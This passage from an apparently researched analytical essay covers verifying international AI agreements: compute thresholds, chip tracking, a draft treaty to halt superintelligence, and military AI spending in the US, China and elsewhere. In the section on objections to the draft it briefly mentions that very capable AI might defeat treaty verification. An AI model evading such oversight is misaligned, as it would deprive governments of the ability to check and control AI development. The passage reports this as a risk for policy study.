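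Rockets show how a technology can move from one category to another. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for missiles and spacecraft. American officials wanted inspectors at both kinds of site, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet military was putting its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known surface pads. American intelligence could tell them apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Coe and Vaynman had credited better satellites with the success of SALT I. *Dual Use Deception* accepts that the satellites helped, but emphasises that the rockets had become easier to distinguish.

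By contrast, the superpowers failed to reach agreement in three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that the necessary disclosures could create an "unacceptable risk".

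Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 24 weapons technologies, some of which they split into periods, making 29 cases. By their count, 23 strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. That is an impressive record, but the same researchers classified both the technologies and the outcomes. Arms control may also have failed in some cases for simpler reasons, such as the lack of any serious effort to ban military lorries.

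They expect AI to fall into the dead zone, as they did in their essay on an "AI cartel", described earlier. Drones have already moved there. Military drones looked distinctive until about 2006, but cheap commercial models have since made it much harder to tell which drones are weapons.

The prediction is plausible, but it goes further than their evidence. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors and electricity, and AI resembles these at least as much as it resembles a missile. They point out that including such technologies, which no agreements limit, would have made their results look stronger. But they acknowledge that states would have gained little from limiting them, so the lack of agreements is weak evidence about inspection.

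Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with technologies in the dead zone, much as the Incidents at Sea Agreement did for ships. They admit that, under such limits, nobody can respond to a violation until the damage is done.

### What a training run leaves behind

Another way out of the dead zone is to count the equipment that produces AI. Developers create a model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well on the training data. The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

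Take a run of 10^24 operations on chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, achieves in practice. The run needs

10^24 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds.

With 1,000 chips, the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At 2025 prices those chips cost about $31 million, and with cooling they draw a little over a megawatt. The developer also needs a building and engineers, so there are invoices, electricity bills and people who know about the run.

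A limit on large training runs would not affect a program that takes little computation to train, such as one that helps a drone boat recognise missile boats. If training it takes 10^20 operations, one chip can do the work in about three days. Technicians can then copy the finished program onto a whole fleet in an afternoon without changing how the boats look.

Large sites are therefore easier for outsiders to detect than small ones. The largest recent runs have used at least a hundred times as many operations as the one above, which at the same speed would require 100,000 chips and more electricity than many towns use. A site like that is hard to hide. A site that draws a megawatt is harder to detect because that is an ordinary amount for a factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that states probably could not rely on detecting secret data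 centres and recommends tracking the chips instead.

Counting chips also avoids the first of Vaynman and Volpe's tests, because inspectors don't need to know whether a run is military or civilian if the limit applies to both. But governments would then have to give up some civilian AI to limit military AI, which SALT I did not require them to do with space rockets.

### What exists and what is only designed

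The proposals for monitoring computing fall into four groups.

| Measure | What it would show | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each advanced chip, and where it is | Export controls cover some sales; no international registry exists |
| Data centre inspection | How many chips a site has and how it uses them | No international inspectorate exists |
| Records of training runs | How many operations a run took, and by what methods | Some domestic rules require reports; no treaty does |
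| On-chip measures | Whether a chip is training a model or running a finished one | Early development |

Several of these proposals build on existing conditions or rules. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so a registry could begin by recording chips at the factory. The European Union already requires developers to notify regulators of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, although its AI law exempts systems used only for military purposes. None of this lets rival governments verify each other's activities, because a government need not share the reports it collects from its own companies.

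On-chip measures would be the least intrusive option if they worked. A tamper-resistant chip could report the kind of work it was doing without revealing the data. That would ease the trade-off between transparency and security that ended many earlier negotiations. Until engineers can build such chips and rivals trust them, inspectors would have to visit the data centres, where military and commercial work may share the same machines.

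*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) assumes that no single method is enough and looks for combinations of methods that cover one another's weak points. It describes six layers of verification and discusses options such as accounting for the operations that chips perform and protecting whistleblowers from their own governments. If each layer independently had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation, the six together would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.6⁶). Real layers would not be fully independent, since a government that obstructs inspectors will probably also silence whistleblowers.

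### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for using these tools comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a full draft treaty. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would last until researchers could show how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

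The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council, and each could verify the other's compliance independently. The treaty would sort training runs by size.

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Only with approval, under monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

These limits are strict enough to rule out training another model like the Chinese DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the resulting model is dangerous.

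To enforce the thresholds, governments would first find existing chips through mandatory reporting, sales records, intelligence, monitoring of electricity use and short-notice inspections. They would then track new chips from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a group below the limit could not reach the prohibited range quickly. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored sites at first, and on-chip measures might later replace some of their visits.

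A limit on operations resembles the limit on launchers in SALT I, because developers can get more out of each operation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^22 operations would match today's run of 10^24 in a little over four years, since 3^4.2 is about 100. Some advances are sudden, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was worth nearly two years of ordinary progress.

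The draft therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This is like banning the development of MIRVs, and it is the most controversial part of the draft. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea but see no alternative. They think verification is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview them, protect whistleblowers, and check that approved training runs used only known methods.

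The Soviet biological weapons programme is a discouraging precedent. It also employed thousands of specialists, and fourteen years passed before one defected. An AI treaty would have inspectors and regular interviews, which the biological ban lacked, but a researcher developing an idea on an ordinary computer is even harder to detect than an anthrax laboratory.

If a country broke the agreement openly, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting its work. Escalating against a nuclear-armed state could risk a war.

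Nobody expects the full treaty soon, so the draft includes a staged plan. States would begin with confidence-building and transparency measures and add binding restrictions as political support grew. Jervis's advice to break large bargains into small steps supports this approach. The danger is that training and research would continue during the early stages, while more chips spread to more places.

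### Objections to the draft

The most obvious objection is that neither great power wants this agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that, but believe leaders would change their minds if they understood the risk of extinction. They say many experts put that risk at around 10 per cent. In the terms used earlier, they are claiming that the race to superintelligence is an assurance game.

An example with invented numbers shows what that claim requires. Suppose a government values building superintelligence first and surviving at 1, its rival doing so at 0.4, and extinction at 0. With a 10 per cent risk of extinction, winning the race is worth 0.9 and losing it 0.36. If the government values a mutual halt at 0.95, it prefers the halt to winning. But if each side has an even chance of winning a race, the government will hold back only when it is at least 84 per cent sure that its rival will too.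 This is why the draft puts so much emphasis on inspection. If the government values the halt at only 0.85, it prefers winning and again faces a Prisoner's Dilemma.

So the treaty depends on what leaders believe about the danger, and experts disagree about how serious it is. In a 2023 survey that the draft cites, 38 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything.

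Critics also worry that the power to track chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. The draft's reply is that a race to superintelligence would concentrate far more power, perhaps in the hands of fewer than ten people, and that narrow legal authority and shared international control could limit abuse. The point about concentrated power will persuade only readers who already expect superintelligence soon. The proposed safeguards are reasonable for democracies, but it is hard to see who would enforce them inside China.

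Others think the draft is too lenient because it leaves the chips in place. A government that quit could start a prohibited training run almost at once, whereas rebuilding might take a decade if the coalition had destroyed the chips and the factories. Scher and colleagues kept the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and they rely on quick detection and a firm response.

They are more worried that the draft's controls on training will eventually not be enough. Once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, governments would also have to control its use, which would require far more intrusive inspections. The same would be true of AI that can automate much of AI research. In 2025 that was a warning about the future, but by late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*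 adds that very capable AI might defeat the verification.

Even if it succeeded completely, the draft would not restrict most military AI. It would stop armed forces from getting much more capable general-purpose models, which would be a major restraint on any government that hopes to use superintelligence to win a war. But small targeting programs like the drone boat's would remain legal, and limiting them would require a separate agreement on autonomous weapons.

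## Military AI spending and deployment since 2023

No agreement in force limits how much military AI a country may buy. If the softer measures have restrained any country since 2023, some effect should be visible in budgets, contracts and deployments.

A cancelled programme, a late delivery, spending below plan, or a weapon redesigned so that a person still chooses the target may be a sign of restraint. Each can also have ordinary causes, such as faulty software or a shortage of money, so it counts as restraint only if something links the decision to a rule, such as an official saying that the rule was the reason. The United States publishes far more than its rivals, so both the build-up and any restraint are easier to see there.

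### American budgets for autonomous systems

The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. For fiscal year 2027, it requested $53.6 billion to cover autonomy, drones and supplying forces under attack, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) gives a higher total because it includes defences against drones.

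Nearly all the money for autonomy would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that tests drones and the software that coordinates them. The fourfold increase in the overall request is a better measure of growth than the increase of about 240-fold in DAWG's budget, although the two years' categories may not match exactly. The DAWG figure overstates growth because the request brings all the department's uncrewed programmes together for the first time, according to a Pentagon official who spoke to Task & Purpose.

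The Pentagon put only $1 billion of DAWG's money in the regular budget and sought the rest through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) called this a gamble because the Republicans might lose a chamber of Congress in November, and they went on to lose both. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). On 23 November, Beinart's *Coons* (2026) reported that the Democratic senator Chris Coons had said Congress had run out of time for one.

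| Stage | Money for DAWG |
|---|---|
| Received for 2026 | $0.2 billion |
| Requested for 2027 | $54.6 billion |
| House and Senate defence policy bills, summer 2026 | $1 billion |
| Senate spending bill, November 2026 | About $4 billion |

The last figure assumes that the $3 billion of "additional" funding in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request. A total of $4 billion would still be about 18 times DAWG's previous budget, but it could leave less for autonomy as a whole than the Pentagon requested for 2026, unless the Army, Navy and Air Force pay for drones from their own budgets. The Pentagon also wanted $29.5 billion for an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal", according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), and all of that depended on reconciliation too.

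Spending therefore looks likely to fall far below plan, but not because of rules on AI. The Senate committee objected to paying for drones with one-time money and wanted steadier funding. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, suggested in June that the department could give up some expensive traditional weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

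Deliveries have also been late for ordinary reasons. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field large numbers of cheap drones to counter China. By 2025 it was struggling, and DAWG absorbed it later that year. An opinion article in Defense One (2026) attributes Replicator's trouble to unsteady funding, the lack of a permanent place in the department, and criticism from Congress over slow progress. The Pentagon can also be slow to spend money it already has. Almost a year after Congress passed an earlier reconciliation law in 2025, the department had committed only half of the defence money in it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

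### Eight AI companies and a new command

The Pentagon's use of general-purpose AI has grown quickly. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their technology on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* adds that 1.3 million of its personnel had used its main AI platform in five months. This figure does not distinguish between uses such as choosing targets and summarising emails.

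The department has not published the contracts. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that it had given Congress no details beyond the "lawful operational use" standard. She asked for the full texts and asked whether any of the eight companies had received narrower terms than the Pentagon offered Anthropic. One of the eight, Reflection, had not yet publicly released a model. Some of the contracts may limit autonomous weapons, but outsiders can't tell, so those limits could not reassure a rival.

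On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. It would have some of the powers of a separate service and connect combat units directly with engineers and companies, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Hegseth presented it as a response to the war in Ukraine, where he thought the side that adapted faster had the advantage. Each service will also set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

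In early December the command was still a plan. Under a memo of 30 November, officials were to discuss its powers with Congress by the end of the year and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. It is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs a law, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate the department's existing powers if Congress does not pass one. Vincent describes the command's mission as building cheap uncrewed forces quickly and winning "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones.

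### China and Russia

China doesn't publish a budget for military AI, so researchers count contracts. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 public notices of AI-related awards by the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each.

These figures should not be compared with the American ones, because they leave out classified contracts, which probably include the most important weapons, and because much of the work is in logistics, data processing or virtual reality. They are more useful for showing the trend. The military published 1,039 awards between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20 per cent. (The paper gives 16 per cent, which does not match its own counts.) The value of the awards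 rose by 12.5 per cent. An earlier study by the same Georgetown University centre, CSET, examined 343 contracts from 2020, but it selected them differently, so its results can't be used to extend the trend back to that year.

Companies that report no state ownership won 764 of the contracts, more than state-owned firms or research institutes did. Vaynman and Volpe expect this mixing of civilian and military work to prevent effective inspection. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of the military's requests for proposals from the same two years, covering areas such as command, surveillance and targeting. The requests show what officers want, but some of those systems may never work or reach a unit.

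Even contract counts are hard to find for Russia. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2026), estimates that Russian military spending rose by 5.9 per cent in 2025 to $190 billion, or 7.5 per cent of the economy, but that total covers all military spending, not just AI. The best-known example of Russian AI in combat is the V2U attack drone described earlier, which can reportedly choose its own targets. Its reported use suggests that Russia is willing to field such weapons, but doesn't show how many it has.

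### Ukraine, Israel and Europe

Armies have the most reason both to use AI and to hide how they use it when they are at war. Horowitz and Kahn write that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza have already brought new AI tools onto the battlefield, but they give no numbers.

American officials often cite Ukraine to justify their own spending. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the 2027 budget, described drones fighting other drones there cheaply and on a large scale. His description of drone warfare is reasonable, but it is a poor guide to autonomy because it doesn't distinguish drones steered by pilots from drones that find their own targets.

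In April 2024, the magazine +972 cited unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in reporting that Lavender, an Israeli military AI program, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. If the report is right, Israel used military AI on a very large scale, but Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because officers still approved the strikes.

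In 2025, Germany was the world's fourth-largest military spender, and European military spending rose by 14 per cent to $864 billion, according to Reuters' *Global military spending rises 2.9% despite US decline over Ukraine freeze* (2026). SIPRI's totals are the most consistent figures available across countries, but they do not separate spending on AI from other military spending.

### Whether this is an arms race

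In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) argued that states were competing over military AI but were not in an arms race. He used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires rivals of roughly comparable strength whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other. Their military spending must grow abnormally fast at the same time, because of their competition rather than domestic politics.

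Wallace considered growth in military spending of 4 to 5 per cent a year, after inflation, to be normal. In an arms race it exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25. A budget doubles in about 16 years at 4.5 per cent growth, seven years at 10 per cent, and three years at 25 per cent.

Scharre accepted that the United States and China were arguably comparable rivals but thought their military AI spending was too low to qualify as an arms race. One estimate put American military spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre added that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that most investment in it came from private companies that weren't building weapons.

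The argument about electricity is sound. The argument about spending is incomplete, because 0.7 per cent is a share of the budget, while Wallace's test concerns growth, and a small item can grow very fast. A race in one kind of weapon can also be invisible in total budgets if a government pays for it by cutting others, as Michael suggested the Pentagon might.

| Measure | Change | Main weakness |
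|---|---|---|
| US military spending, 2024 to 2025 | −7.5% | Fell as Washington halted new military aid to Ukraine |
| Chinese military spending, 2024 to 2025 | +7.4% | An outside estimate |
| Russian military spending, 2024 to 2025 | +5.9% | An outside estimate, in wartime |
| US requests for autonomous systems, 2026 to 2027 | +300% | Congress will probably not fund most of it |
| Value of public Chinese military AI contracts, May–December 2023 to May–December 2024 | +12.5% | Leaves out secret contracts |

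Neither the United States nor China increased its total military spending by Wallace's threshold of 10 per cent in 2025. The Pentagon's full request for 2027 would have exceeded it, at 44 per cent above the previous year, but the Senate's bill of nearly $1.1 trillion would be an increase of less than 10 per cent. SIPRI found that military spending outside the United States grew by 9.2 per cent, just under the threshold. Europe exceeded it, so by this measure Europe and Russia look closer to an arms race than the United States and China do.

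For AI alone, the American and Chinese figures are both above 10 per cent. But the American figure is a request that Congress seems unlikely to grant, and the Chinese figure covers a small, public part of China's purchases in a single year.

The causes of this spending are also mixed. Hegseth, quoted by Lawfare, has said that military AI "is going to be a race", and the Pentagon designed Replicator with China in mind. McFaul and colleagues write that Beijing considers AI essential to matching and then surpassing the American military. But Whitney and Hegseth justified the newest American plans mainly by what they had seen in Ukraine, and the United States would probably be buying cheap drones now even if China were not buying them.

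So the competition is closer to an arms race than it was in 2021, but the figures don't establish one in Wallace's sense. According to an essay from CEPA, a Washington think tank, there are so many statistics on AI, and so little agreement about which ones matter, that a clever selection can support any story. Quoting the 240-fold increase in DAWG's budget without explaining it would be an example of such selective use.

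Scharre was concerned despite the absence of an arms race, because he saw a security dilemma in which each side automates more of its operations to keep up with the other, until battles move too fast for people to control. Stock exchanges have a similar problem with high-speed trading, but unlike states, they have a regulator that can make them halt trading when prices move too quickly.

Scharre also cited the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, as an older example of what can happen when armed forces skimp on tests. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 service members in April 2000.

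### Programmes that a rule may have changed

The clearest effect of recent American rules has been faster adoption. Within four months of Hegseth's "any lawful use" strategy, the Pentagon had agreements with eight suppliers on similar terms, and the June memorandum directed agencies to adopt AI even faster.

Section 837 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 is the nearest thing to a rule that holds back an autonomy programme. It would limit DAWG's funds, and Hegseth's travel budget, until the Pentagon delivers reports that earlier defence acts required. Liberal institutionalists would recognise this exchange of money for information, though here the information goes to Congress and not to a rival. Senators from both parties may welcome it. Joni Ernst, a Republican, told a hearing in May that policy had to grow along with DAWG's budget and that "this is where we probably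 lag behind", according to Army Times (2026).

Section 837 had not become law by September, and its effect would be modest even if it did. The limit would end once the Pentagon submitted the reports, regardless of their content, so a determined department could meet the condition in weeks and buy every drone it had planned.

Directive 3000.09 exempts semi-autonomous drones from its senior reviews, so a project manager in a hurry has a good reason to let an operator pick each target. If a manager chose a design for that reason, the directive would have preserved a human decision that the armed forces might otherwise have automated.

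The Altius drones described earlier, whose operators reportedly approve each target, are consistent with this account, but equally consistent with commanders not trusting the software. An internal memo comparing the two designs, with the senior review listed as a drawback of the autonomous one, would help show which explanation is right.

Even then, the directive would have changed how the drones work without changing the number the Pentagon buys. The United States would still have shown some restraint by fielding fewer autonomous weapons than it could have, but a rival would not see that restraint by counting drones.

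Company rules had less effect, since other suppliers replaced both Google and Anthropic. Outside the United States, no government is known to have cancelled or delayed a military AI programme since 2023 because of a declaration, a summit text or its own ethical principles.

### Why the record says little about cause

Nobody knows what the United States would have bought without Directive 3000.09, or what the Dutch would have bought without the summits they helped to found. War and falling prices were increasing purchases at the same time. Whitney said that drones now change within weeks, and an army that sees this in Ukraine will want more of them regardless of any agreement it has signed. If those pressures quadrupled a country's purchases and a rule cut that total by a tenth, purchases would still be 3.6 times their earlier level, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the rule did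 nothing.

Secrecy makes small effects even harder to find. Suppose a country considers 40 autonomous weapons, a rule stops one in 20 of them, and one in four of those refusals becomes public. The chance that outsiders hear of no refusal at all is then

(1 − 0.05 × 0.25)^40 ≈ 0.60.

If the rule stopped one weapon in four, the chance of seeing no public cases would fall to about 8 per cent. The lack of public cases is therefore decent evidence against a large effect but almost no evidence against a small one. If refusals almost never became public, which may be true in China, it would not be evidence against a large effect either.

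At first sight, military spending seems, surprisingly, to have grown faster in states that endorsed the A Coruña text than in states that did not. SIPRI reports that spending in 2025 rose by 14 per cent in Europe, where many of the endorsing states are, and by 8.1 per cent in Asia and Oceania. SIPRI counts Russia as part of Europe, and without it the European increase was about 16 per cent. Spending fell by about 7 per cent in the United States and rose by about 7 per cent in China, neither of which endorsed the text.

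These spending totals do not show that endorsing principles makes a country arm faster. European countries are spending more because of Russia, the totals cover whole armed forces rather than AI alone, and the spending preceded the February 2026 summit. Comparing spending with endorsements at the earlier summits is no more informative, since the United States endorsed both texts and China endorsed one.

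The six NATO members that border Russia would make a fairer comparison, because they fear the same neighbour but split over the A Coruña text. Researchers could compare what each spends on autonomous weapons before and after 2026, and how many of those weapons can attack without an operator's approval. The six governments would first have to publish budgets that list autonomous weapons separately, and six countries would still be too few for firm conclusions.
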